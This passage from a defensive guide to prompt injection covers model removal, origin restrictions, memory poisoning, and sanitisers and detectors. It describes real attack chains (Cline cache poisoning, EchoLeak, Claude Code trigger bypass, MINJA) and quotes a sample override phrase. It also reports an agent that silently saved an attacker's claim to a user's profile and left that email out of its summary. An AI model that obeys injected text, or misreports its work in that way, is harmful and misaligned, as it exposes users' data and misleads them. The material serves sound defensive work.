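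Liu and Srikanth tested PACE on 71 new pages from 16 publishers. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops if the program misses part of the article or includes something else. PACE scored 0.976, compared with 0.980 for parsers that programmers had written by hand for each publisher and 0.954 for the best general-purpose tool. It scored only 0.516 at identifying the images that belong to an article. Avoiding a model call for every page should also save time and money, although they didn't measure how much.

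They didn't test it against prompt injection either. The design has some protection, because the model only fills in settings for a fixed program, and a person can read those settings before anyone uses them. But the sample pages are untrusted text. An injection in one might produce a configuration that collects readers' comments instead of the article, so the developer should choose the samples carefully and check the result.

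PACE also passes on whatever the article contains. It prepares web pages for language models, so an injection in the body of an article would reach the next model intact. The shop would avoid this problem if its program extracted only prices and rejected anything that wasn't a number.

In *RuleChef* (2026), a model likewise writes extraction rules, which people can then edit. F1 scores varied by about three percentage points in either direction across repeated runs, so a developer should test one set of rules and keep it, since a new set could perform differently.

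### The SQL agent

The program is harder to write in advance when users can ask any question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine an agent that answers questions about a company's databases, such as how salaries are distributed in a department. In the usual design, the model writes an SQL query, reads the rows it returns, writes Python code to analyse them, and repeats the process until the answer looks good enough. If an outsider has written instructions in one of those rows, the model may follow them.

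In the safer design, the model writes the code but never reads the rows. Suppose the furniture shop's manager asks which sofas customers returned most often last month, and the database includes reasons that customers typed into the returns form:

1. The model reads the question and a description of the database's tables and columns.
2. It writes a query that selects last month's returns, and a program that counts them by product and draws a chart.
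3. Ordinary software runs the query and the program and shows the chart to the manager.

A customer could have typed an injection as the reason for a return, but no model would read it.

The drawback is that the model can't judge whether the results answer the question. If the database listed some of the sofas as "couches", the ordinary agent might notice that the list was too short and try another query. The safer one would give the manager an incomplete chart without warning. It also couldn't read the customers' reasons and group them into themes, though a program could count particular words. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the agent can still do its basic job of writing a single query and then analysing and plotting the results.

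Developers can undo the protection by accident. If they send a crashed program's error message back to the model so that it can correct the code, the message may quote a value from the database. Showing the model a few sample rows to help it write better queries also exposes it to database values. A safer repair loop would return only fixed error codes, such as one for a missing column.

The person asking the question can still inject instructions and might get the model to write harmful Python code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs, and expect no loss of usefulness. But the sandbox can't prevent the chart from revealing someone's salary, so the database also has to limit which data each user can query. They reject asking the user to approve every data transfer, because the number of requests would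 grow with every question and every repeated query.

### Withdrawing a feature after an attack

Organisations sometimes remove a model only after someone has found a way to exploit it. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, did so in February 2026. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the company had used Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone could submit a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it.

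The sorting job could read Cline's code and edit bug reports, but it couldn't change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published new versions of Cline's software. An injection in the title of a bug report could have made Claude fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put tampered ones in their place. The publishing job would have loaded the tampered files that night, giving the attacker access to the credentials for releasing software in Cline's name.

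Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on February 9. It then removed the feature within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong credential for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, somebody used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed an extra program, which happened to be harmless. The unauthorised version remained available for about eight hours.

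Removing the model closed the route, but didn't invalidate a credential that had already been exposed. A company that withdraws a feature has to replace every credential the feature could have reached, directly or through shared storage, and confirm that the old ones no longer work. Cline had relied on a management page that showed no active credentials, but now tests the credentials themselves. It hasn't ruled out automating the work again, but says any future version will be read-only and unable to run commands.

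### Whether removal is a complete cure

Like Hamiel, IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* says the only sure way to prevent prompt injection is to avoid language models entirely, though it adds that organisations needn't give up the technology. Prompt injection is indeed impossible in an application that contains no model. When a developer removes the model from a single step, the guarantee covers only that step, and text from it may still reach a model elsewhere. For example, the furniture shop's checkout uses ordinary code, but the assistant can later read the delivery notes that customers type there.

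Ordinary software has its own flaws. The refund form could be open to SQL injection, or the programmer could forget to check that an order belongs to the customer requesting the refund. Removing the model is still worthwhile, because these mistakes have reliable fixes.

A supplier may also have connected a model to software that looks ordinary. In 2026, researchers at Rein Security said they could inject instructions into a large retailer's AI shopping assistant through the standard search field in the retailer's app, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. The shop should ask its suppliers which of their products send text to a model, and require notice before they add one.

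The hardest route to close is employees' own use of AI assistants. An employee may paste a long complaint into a personal assistant for a summary, or connect the assistant to a work mailbox. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that once a user has linked ChatGPT to Gmail, it can read incoming emails, including text the sender has hidden from human readers.

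A web page that doesn't use a language model can still send instructions to a reader's AI assistant. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that Microsoft found companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. They worked better on some assistants than on others. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that free tools make the technique trivially easy to use.

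The furniture shop could remove every model from its own software and still be exposed in this way. If staff want summaries of long emails, the shop could give them an assistant with no tools, saved memory or access to the mailbox. An injection could then distort a summary, but it couldn't issue a refund or send out the customer records.

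## Restricting who can supply text to the model

An organisation that needs a model for a step can still choose whose text the model reads. A rule about origin admits or refuses text based on who wrote it or where it came from, so it works even when nobody recognises the attack. Rules about wording are easier to evade. Willison (2025), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes how the discoverers of EchoLeak got an email past Microsoft's injection classifiers by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. A rule that kept outside mail away from Copilot would have stopped that email regardless of its wording, but it would also have kept Copilot from helping with messages from clients or suppliers.

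Restricting who can supply text to the model lowers $n$ in the harm formula but not $p$, so an attack from an approved source is as likely to work as before.

### Known senders and project members

The furniture shop could let its assistant answer only messages that customers send after logging in, and leave ordinary email to staff. A login is better evidence of who sent a message than the sender's address on an email, which anyone can forge if the receiving system doesn't check it. The rule would stop bulk attacks from throwaway addresses, and the shop would know which account had sent an attack. It would also turn away people who haven't bought anything yet, such as the customer with the tight staircase.

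If the shop gives accounts only to people with an order, an attacker can buy something cheap to get an account. A $20 cushion would pay for itself with the first fraudulent message, since each is worth $50 on average.

GitHub offers a more graded restriction for agents that work on software projects. Each project keeps its code and discussions in a repository, and on most public repositories anyone can file a bug report or request, called an issue. GitHub's "integrity filtering" removes items below a chosen level of trust before the model sees them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that trust comes from the maintainers, the people who run the project. An item counts as trustworthy if its author has a recognised role in the project or a maintainer has accepted it.

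| Minimum level | What the agent can read | Suitable work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that maintainers have accepted into the main code | Reviewing and reorganising code | All open discussion |
| Approved | The above, plus text from owners, members and collaborators | Updating documentation | Outsiders' bug reports |
| Unapproved | The above, plus text from outside contributors | Sorting bug reports | Reports from people with no history in the project |
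| None | Everything except text from blocked accounts | Detecting spam | Nothing, so a person should review the results |

According to GitHub, the default is "approved" for public repositories, while private ones have no filter. A maintainer can admit a stranger's useful report by adding a label or, if the project enables it, a thumbs-up. But someone has to read the report first and may miss text the sender hid.

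### Chosen sites and collections

An allow-list permits only the items on it. OpenAI provided one for websites when it gave its coding agent Codex internet access in June 2025. Access was off by default, and users who turned it on could choose which sites Codex could reach. Willison approved of the design but noted that the ready-made list contained 71 domains, mostly sites for downloading packages of reusable code. Strangers can publish on many such sites, so an approved site can still contain text from untrusted authors.

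A shorter list is safer but less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that a coding agent is significantly less usable if it can read only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. The shop would lose less by letting its assistant search only the catalogue, the returns policy and the assembly guides, all written by staff. This would block instructions planted on web pages, but the assistant could no longer check a courier's website for news of a strike.

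The restriction works only if outsiders can't add to the collection. The EchoLeak attack exploited Copilot's ability to search incoming mail. The malicious email contained several passages written as guides to common subjects, such as employee onboarding, so that Copilot would retrieve the email when a user asked an innocent question about one of them.

### Selected fields

Many tasks don't require the model to read the whole message. A booking assistant needs its user's free times but not the descriptions of calendar events, which other people may have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest withholding those descriptions. The assistant then can't read an injection in an invitation's description, but it also can't see that an event described as "lunch, can move if necessary" is flexible.

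The furniture shop could withhold delivery notes from the assistant in the same way. Ordinary software would print them for the driver. Customers who wanted to confirm what they had written would have to check their account page instead of asking the assistant.

Even short text fields can carry an injection. In the Cline case, an issue's title alone could carry the attack, and an email's sender field can include a display name chosen by the sender. Dates, numbers and choices from a fixed list leave no room for instructions. NCC Group, a security consultancy, calls these safe types and insists that ordinary code check them, because a model that has read an injection could falsely label its output as safe. An attacker can still supply a wrong number, such as an absurd quantity to order.

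### Separate sessions

The shop should also keep one customer's text out of another's session. Each conversation would start without text from earlier ones, and the assistant would have access only to the logged-in customer's record. An injection from one customer then couldn't change the answers another receives, or reach the other 49,999 records.

Shared memory would undo this separation. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user's queries corrupt the memory an agent uses for all users. The attack reportedly succeeded more than 70% of the time on most test datasets. The attacker needs no special privileges, so a login requirement alone wouldn't prevent it.

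Separation also has a drawback. An assistant that handles one customer at a time can't detect that thirty of them have complained about the same hinge. The shop could have ordinary code count complaints by product, but that would catch only problems that somebody had created a category for.

### Three measures for a customer service chatbot

Even a logged-in customer may send an attack, sometimes unknowingly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine this problem in a case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. A criminal might trick a customer into pasting in a prompt that makes the chatbot look up the customer's data and hide it in a link. Or the customer might get the chatbot to insult the retailer, then post a screenshot.

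A topic classifier can let through a mixed request, such as a question about a sofa's width followed by a demand for a rude poem about the shop. It also refuses a few legitimate questions.

A list of accepted requests is stricter. The developer writes down what customers might legitimately want, such as "show the status of my latest order". Software converts each listed request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the incoming message. It then compares the two lists, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

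$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and lower the more they diverge. If the best match exceeds a threshold the developer chooses, the system should run that stored request and discard the customer's wording, since passing the original message to the model would let the rude poem through again.

An attacker can manipulate embeddings, but can at most make the system select the wrong item from the list. Showing an order status by mistake is harmless, but a mistaken cancellation can do more harm, so cancellations should require the customer's confirmation. The drawback of this design is that it doesn't handle unforeseen requests. For example, a customer who asks whether a sofa's fabric is safe for a parrot will probably get a refusal.

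Context minimisation allows a more natural reply. The context is all the text that the model receives in one call, and this measure removes the customer's words from it before the model writes the answer:

1. The model reads the customer's message and turns it into a structured request, such as a price lookup for a particular sofa.
2. Ordinary software checks the request and carries it out.
3. The system discards the customer's message.
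4. A fresh call gives the model only the request and the result, and the model writes the reply.

If the message also included a demand for a 90% discount, the demand would not reach the model writing the reply. Legitimate details would be lost too. A customer who wrote in Spanish might get an English answer unless the request had a field for the language, and a follow-up such as "does it come in blue?" would make no sense without the earlier exchange.

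The protection depends on what text remains after the third step. In another case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a medical chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and explains the diagnosis. If only the patient's message is deleted, the summary may still repeat an injection. Deleting the summary as well gives stronger protection, but the explanation then can't respond to anything the patient said. Replacing the summary with a form that has no free-text fields keeps most of the chatbot's usefulness, if the symptoms fit the form.

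For long conversations, NCC Group recommends replacing the output of any model that has read untrusted text with a placeholder before a model with access to tools receives the conversation history. Otherwise, an injection in a product review could survive in the summary of that review and take effect several messages later.

### Trusted sources that carry strangers' text

A rule that admits text based on its origin can fail when it defines the source too broadly. A shop might treat its product catalogue as internal because staff write the descriptions, but customers write the reviews on the same pages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk from a retailer's internal documents low only if they assume that the chatbot's searches exclude reviews.

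GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, GitHub's filter will still mark the attacker's comments as approved. The project can block the account, but according to GitHub's documentation, setup steps that run before the agent use the minimum trust level and not the list of blocked users.

This mistake is especially easy to make with code repositories, because a project's owner may think of everything in the repository as the project's own. The GitHub tool in Willison's trifecta example had this weakness. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that when a user simply asked Claude to look at the issues, an issue written by a stranger could make it publish the names of the user's private repositories. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed a similar flaw in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows, the product that includes integrity filtering. SiliconANGLE's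 *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an attacker could extract private data by posting one issue in a public repository.

### A check that trusted any app

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Actions runs Claude automatically when, for example, somebody opens an issue. By default, the tool could change a project's code, so Anthropic let it be started only by people with permission to change that code (write access). Anthropic exempted apps, which the tool recognised by a "bot" suffix in the account name, on the assumption that a repository's administrators had installed any app active there.

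*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains why that assumption was wrong. Anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue in someone else's public repository. A stranger's text could therefore reach Claude in a job that was meant to accept only trusted input. Anthropic ran the tool on the repository containing the tool's own code, so a successful attacker could have altered the code used by every other project that relied on it.

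RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by blocking apps by default from starting the tool. One of the tool's two modes already checked that the account belonged to a person, and the fix added the same check to the other mode.

He also found that an attacker with permission to edit issues could rewrite a trusted user's issue after it was posted but before Claude read it. The tool checked who had started the job, which did not reveal that someone else had written the text. Anthropic changed the rule so that Claude ignores issues and comments edited after the job is triggered. In August 2026, CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* described how a collaborator without write access could still get later text into an authorised job by moving the cutoff.

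In June 2026, GitHub introduced central controls over which people, roles and apps can trigger automated jobs (GitHub, 2026). These controls don't filter the comments that a job reads once a trusted person has started it, so a project needs separate rules for who can start an agent and whose text it can read.

Some projects did not restrict who could supply text to the model. Anthropic's example configuration for sorting issues let any GitHub user start the job, and many projects copied it, although Anthropic's documentation described that setting as risky. Cline used the same setting and also let Claude run commands. Rizwan compares this combination to giving every GitHub user the ability to run commands on the machine. Microsoft (2026) recommends treating any such job as high-risk if it reads untrusted text and can also access secrets, read files or communicate externally.

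### Instructions stored in memory

Some assistants save facts and preferences for later sessions. An attacker who gets a false statement into this memory can influence answers long after the original text is gone. Security researchers call this attack memory poisoning.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Faizan, Forcepoint, 2026) illustrates the idea with an imaginary travel assistant. The assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains hidden instructions to remember a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. It saves this as a fact, and when the user's flight is cancelled a month later, it recommends the fake company. By then the assistant treats the statement as trusted knowledge, even though it came from an untrusted page.

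Forcepoint's example is weak evidence about real assistants. The company calls it a concept, and the accompanying program doesn't use a language model. The program searches the page for phrases the attacker is known to have used, saves what it finds and repeats it when a question contains certain keywords.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) is more convincing because it includes a successful attack on a working agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. The agent had four unread emails, and the attacker had disguised one as a routine note from the user to himself. When the user asked for a summary, the agent saved the attacker's statement in the user's permanent profile and left that email out of the summary. The user saw only the chat, so he couldn't tell that his profile had changed.

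Companies have tried milder versions on the public, such as the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier. Microsoft (2026) illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief who clicks one and, weeks later, signs a contract worth millions on the assistant's advice. Microsoft also found real attempts, but they don't prove that anyone acted on such advice.

The simplest restriction is to save only what the user has confirmed. The furniture shop's customers could set a preferred delivery day on a form, and ordinary code would store it. But the assistant would then forget useful details that customers mention only in passing. Faizan proposes a less strict rule, in which each memory includes its source, its date and whether the user confirmed it, and the assistant asks before accepting anything that contradicts an earlier memory.

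He also suggests scoring memories for risk, but the scoring in his sample program is crude. An unconfirmed memory gets 25 points, the word "booking" adds another 25, and the program rejects any memory that reaches 50. It would therefore reject a harmless unconfirmed note that a customer's booking is for Tuesday.

### Signs that the restriction is eroding

Origin rules tend to weaken through small changes that each seem reasonable. A new connector is the easiest of these to spot. If the shop links its catalogue to a review website, everyone who can post a review there can now supply text to the assistant. Whoever approves the connection should check who can add or edit text in the connected service, and check again when the supplier adds features.

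Exception lists tend to grow because people complain when a message is refused but usually don't notice when one is wrongly admitted. Each exception should have a named owner, a reason and an expiry date. Shared lists need extra attention because an entry made for one job can apply to others. GitHub, for example, lets an organisation keep a central list of trusted users, which it adds to each automated job's own list. A contractor trusted for sorting bug reports may therefore also become a trusted source for an agent that changes code.

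Records of refused text can also reveal problems. GitHub logs every item its filter removes, along with the author and the reason. If a busy public project suddenly has no filtered items, somebody may have lowered the trust level, or text may be arriving by a route the filter doesn't cover. A very high number suggests the filter is refusing legitimate work and staff may soon look for a way around it.

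Stored summaries are harder to audit. Suppose the assistant adds "customer has approval for refunds to a new account" to a customer's record. Six months later, nobody can tell whether a manager decided this or the customer wrote it in an email. The shop should label each summary with its sources and the trust level of the least trusted one, so that any monitor that later checks where a tool call's data came from can use the label. It should treat existing summaries without a recorded source as untrusted text, even if they are in its own database.

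## Cleaning and screening the text that is let in

The furniture shop takes email from the public, so it can't keep strangers' text away from its assistant by filtering on where the text comes from. It can still clean or screen each message before the model reads it. The simplest measures use ordinary code to count characters or strip hidden text. More advanced ones use a second model to detect attacks, but an attacker can try to fool that model too.

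### Why escaping works for SQL but not for English

Besides using parameterised queries, programmers can defend against SQL injection by escaping the input. In SQL, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text. If a program pastes the name O'Brien into a query, the text ends after the O and the database parses the rest as part of the command. Escaping doubles the apostrophe, so the database treats it as part of the name. This works because SQL has a fixed grammar in which only a few characters can end a value, so the programmer can list them all without needing to know what the input means.

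English has no such characters. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives "Please print Yes" as an example of an injection that looks harmless. Blocking the word "ignore" would catch some attacks, but it would also block a customer's request that the shop ignore her last email, and an attacker could write "disregard" instead. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with SQL and concludes that cleaning a prompt requires understanding what the text is meant to do.

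### Length limits and hidden text

A length limit can be enforced without interpreting the text. The shop could cap delivery notes at 200 characters, which is enough for a gate code but too short for the long, code-like passages that Gray Swan's chief scientist warns about. Short attacks would still fit. One of Geng and colleagues' examples, which tells the model to ignore previous instructions and output "Pwned!", is only 46 characters long. Format rules, such as allowing only digits in an order number, are stronger, but they can't be applied to the body of an email because it has no fixed format.

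Ordinary code can also remove text that a person would never see in web pages and documents, including comments, white letters on a white background, invisible characters, and metadata such as a file's author field. The shop would lose almost nothing by stripping these from incoming email, but it would have to be careful with invisible characters because some of them hold emoji together or affect spelling in languages such as Persian. Staff who review a cleaned message see the same words as the model. Cleaning does not remove an injection in visible text, such as one in a delivery note.

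Coding agents need more of the text that stripping would remove. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, with injections planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. In the paper's illustration, a comment in a program tells the agent to upload the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. Programmers write comments to explain their code, so an agent that can't read them will understand the code less well. It can hardly work without file names or terminal output.

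### Marking untrusted passages

In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, which leaves untrusted text in place but makes it look different from the developer's instructions. The program can put markers around the text, insert a symbol between the words, or encode the whole passage. A customer's email might reach the model as "my^sofa^arrived^damaged", along with an instruction not to obey anything written that way. The marking is only text, so the model may disregard it.

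Nguyen and colleagues tested a form of marking that labels each piece of text with its origin, such as a file. They chose a part of the INFUSE benchmark where agents were especially vulnerable, with 20 attacks and up to ten tasks. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 19.6% across the full benchmark. Labelling lowered the attack success rate by 32.5 percentage points on average. It helped all five models tested, but Gemma-3-12B lost 18.3 points on its score for completing legitimate tasks.

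Explicit warnings against injected instructions worked better still, leaving an attack success rate of 14.3%. The warnings raised the score on legitimate tasks by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B.

Geng and colleagues got a very different result when they gave a warning of this kind to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, along with long research papers containing injections. Attacks succeeded 97% of the time with the warning and 92% without it. The two tests used different models, attacks and lengths of text, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. A warning takes little effort to add, but a developer has to test it on the system that will use it.

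Developers can also mark text using the role labels in a conversation. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank system messages above user messages and give the results of tool calls no authority. A developer could therefore present untrusted text as if a tool had returned it. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, expected this to help. They tested it on seven models acting as judges, in tasks such as marking answers to maths problems as correct or incorrect. An automated attacker had seven rounds to improve its text against each prompt arrangement, so all of them faced similar pressure.

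The mock tool call made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers, attacks succeeded 43% of the time if the answer was in an ordinary user message. Adding a warning not to trust the answer reduced this to 2%, but combining a warning with the mock tool call raised it to 63%.

Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn in training to treat tool results as facts, because search and calculation results are usually right. Many of the successful attack texts included a claim that some system had already verified the answer. The experiment covered only judging tasks, used a single attack text for all questions, and ran most models without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium level of reasoning, those with the mock tool call succeeded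 27% of the time, down from 97%, but the attacker couldn't adjust its text to the reasoning.

### Paraphrasing

A model can also rewrite untrusted text before the main model reads it. This can destroy strings of odd characters that an attacker has tuned to a particular model. It does less against attacks in plain English, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the instruction. On INFUSE's vulnerable subset, paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate by 16.3 points on average, about half as much as labelling, but attacks on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B became slightly more successful.

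The paraphrasing model can itself follow the injected instruction. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) found that it did so in 82.7% of cases. Paraphrasing still scored well as a defence because the main model then never received the instruction. Datta and colleagues say this could be acceptable if the paraphraser is isolated and has no tools. At the furniture shop, though, instead of the customer's email, the assistant might receive whatever the attacker made the paraphraser write.

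### Detectors and false alarms

A detector checks text for injections. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of attacks. According to Zhong and colleagues, these depend heavily on patterns from known attacks, such as the word "ignore", so they flag harmless text that has those patterns and miss attacks that don't. Another approach, known-answer detection, prompts a model for a known answer, such as a secret code, and adds the untrusted text to the prompt. If the model doesn't give that answer, something in the text has probably diverted it.

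Long documents are difficult for both types, since the injection may be one sentence among hundreds. Geng and colleagues tested three detectors on texts of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. DataSentinel, which uses known-answer detection, and Attention Tracker, which uses a model's internal signals, both flagged every document, including the clean ones. Meta's Prompt Guard raised no false alarms but missed between 50% and 99% of the injections, depending on the dataset.

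In the INFUSE test, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard still let about 44% of attacks succeed. Both are classifiers for harmful content in chats, which may explain why they did poorly on instructions embedded in files.

Even a far more accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 messages are malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of harmless messages:

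- It catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 attacks.
- It raises 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5+99.9}\approx 8.7\%$$

The furniture shop receives 10,000 messages in five days, so its staff would check about 22 alarms a day to find two daily attacks. After a week, they might well stop reading carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless message in 1,000. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. The shop's table of expected harm was based on 130 attacks a month among 60,000 messages, and at that rate about 17% of alarms would be real.

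The developer also has to decide what to do with flagged messages. Blocking them would leave about 100 genuine customers without an answer for every 10,000 messages. It would also let attackers suppress other people's documents. Datta and colleagues imagine a system that discards a 50-page financial report because someone has slipped one malicious sentence into it. A milder response would be to send flagged messages to an assistant without tools, which could draft a reply for staff to check. False alarms would then take up some of the shop's time but wouldn't lose it any customers.

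### PISanitizer

A sanitiser deletes the suspected injection and keeps the rest, so that the task can continue. Geng and colleagues' PISanitizer does this by deliberately letting a model fall for the attack. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others when it produces the next token. The process has five steps:

1. A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the untrusted text with an instruction to do anything the text says. It doesn't receive the user's request.
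2. The model produces a single token, and the software records how much attention that token paid to each token of the text.
3. The software turns these records into one score per token, smooths the scores and looks for peaks. It merges peaks that are close together, since an instruction usually runs over several consecutive words.
4. If the highest-scoring group is above a threshold, the software deletes it. It then repeats the process, up to five times in all, in case the text contains several injections.
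5. The main model receives what is left, together with the user's request.

A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel. If $a_k^{lh}$ is the attention paid to token $k$ by head $h$ in layer $l$, and each layer has $H$ heads, the score in the third step is

$$s_k=\max_{l}\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_k^{lh}$$

The formula averages over the heads within each layer and then takes the highest of these averages. Only some layers respond strongly to an injection, so averaging over all the layers would weaken the signal.

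Attackers face a tradeoff under this design because a more compelling instruction attracts more attention, which makes the software more likely to delete it.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on 100 examples from each of six datasets in LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. The next table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model. The first attack combines several familiar tricks, such as claiming that the task is complete. The second adds a string of characters that a program has optimised against the model. Task scores run from 0 to 1, but each task is scored differently, so scores can't be compared across rows.

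| Task | Success of combined attack, before and after cleaning | Success of optimised attack, before and after cleaning | Task score on clean text | Task score after combined attack and cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 92%, 0% | 96%, 2% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Questions across several documents | 66%, 1% | 96%, 2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Summaries of government reports | 97%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
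| Summaries of several news articles | 91%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Completing a program | 73%, 0% | 82%, 0% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Matching a summary to its paragraph | 27%, 1% | 94%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On clean text, PISanitizer left all six scores unchanged and removed less than one token per document on average. Cleaning took about 1.8 seconds. The drop in the programming task probably occurs because PISanitizer sometimes deletes a few legitimate tokens next to the injection, and code is sensitive to missing pieces. Because the cleaning model is separate, PISanitizer also works with commercial models whose internals the developer can't inspect. Zhong and colleagues' own sanitiser, Rennervate, also finds injected tokens by their attention patterns, but it needs access to the main model's internals.

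### SONAR

Datta and colleagues' SONAR works with whole sentences. It uses a model trained for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The model returns a probability for each possibility. It doesn't follow instructions and can't write text or call a tool, so an injection can't make it carry out a task, although an attacker can still try to make it give a wrong score.

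SONAR compares each sentence of the untrusted text with the trusted instruction, such as "Summarize this document". A sentence about a company's revenue neither supports nor contradicts that instruction, so its scores are near zero. A demand to ignore the instruction and print something else contradicts it. For each sentence $S_i$ and trusted instruction $I$, SONAR calculates two numbers:

$$a_i=p_{\text{support}}(I,S_i)-p_{\text{contradict}}(I,S_i)\qquad c_i=p_{\text{contradict}}(S_i,I)$$

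A low $a_i$ means that the instruction conflicts with the sentence, and a high $c_i$ means that the sentence conflicts with the instruction. The two can differ because the inference model gives different answers depending on which sentence comes first. SONAR then proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how far each sentence's $a_i$ and $c_i$ are from the average for that text, in standard deviations, and combines them into a suspicion score. Sentences whose score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean become "seeds".
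2. Sentences that read like commands also become seeds, even if they don't contradict the instruction. If there are still no seeds, SONAR picks the most suspicious sentence.
3. It extends each seed to neighbouring sentences that also fit poorly with the instruction, and to nearby sentences closely linked to the seed in meaning.
4. It deletes all of these and joins the remaining sentences in their original order.

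SONAR can catch quite subtle attacks because it compares sentences with the rest of the text. In a technical manual where the typical contradiction score is 0.02, a sentence with a score of 0.20 stands out, but a fixed threshold of 0.50 would miss it. The third step is essential. When Datta and colleagues deleted only the seeds, one type of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time instead of 1.4%, because the rest of the injection was still there.

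SONAR was tested on three collections of attacks. On 208 prompts from AlpacaFarm, with Llama 3 8B as the main model, between 0% and 1.9% of attacks succeeded after cleaning, depending on the type of attack. On Open-Prompt-Injection, which hides one language task inside another, most reported success rates were below 6% and the highest was 8.7%. The third collection, BIPIA, includes emails, questions, summaries and programming problems. Programming was the hardest category, where SONAR reduced the attack success rate from 83.0% to 15.0% and the best rival defence reduced it to 36.5%. SONAR splits text into sentences, which suits ordinary prose better than code.

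SONAR interferes with legitimate work more than PISanitizer did in its own tests. On clean AlpacaFarm prompts, the share of tasks that the models completed fell by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, because SONAR's second step always picks something to delete. Those prompts had only 2.2 sentences of outside text on average, so losing even one is serious. SONAR is fast, however, taking between 0.04 and 0.33 seconds.

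### Where sanitisers would fail at the shop

Both sanitisers assume that the untrusted text contains no legitimate instructions. That is true of a news article, but the shop's mail includes requests from customers, such as "Please send the replacement to my new address". PISanitizer looks for the words that a model would act on, and SONAR treats sentences that read like commands as suspicious, so either one might delete the customer's request. The shop could more sensibly use a sanitiser on product reviews before a model summarises them.

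SONAR has another weakness with very short texts. If it marks every sentence for deletion, it keeps the least suspicious one so that the main model still receives some text. A one-sentence delivery note would therefore always get through, even if that sentence was an injection. This rule applied to fewer than 6.2% of the test prompts, but delivery notes are often one sentence long.

Neither method is designed for false statements. "The manager has approved this refund" gives no order, yet it could persuade an assistant to pay.

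The two papers also measure attack success differently. In most of Geng and colleagues' tests, an attack counts as successful only if the main model's output begins with the attacker's text. Datta and colleagues criticise that rule because a model may do the user's task first and the attacker's afterwards. When they counted attacks that succeeded anywhere in the output, 38% of the simplest attacks worked against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injections. The narrow rule probably doesn't fully explain PISanitizer's near-zero attack success rates, since PISanitizer did equally well on two types of attack for which Geng and colleagues used a language model to judge the whole output.

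### Results against adaptive attackers

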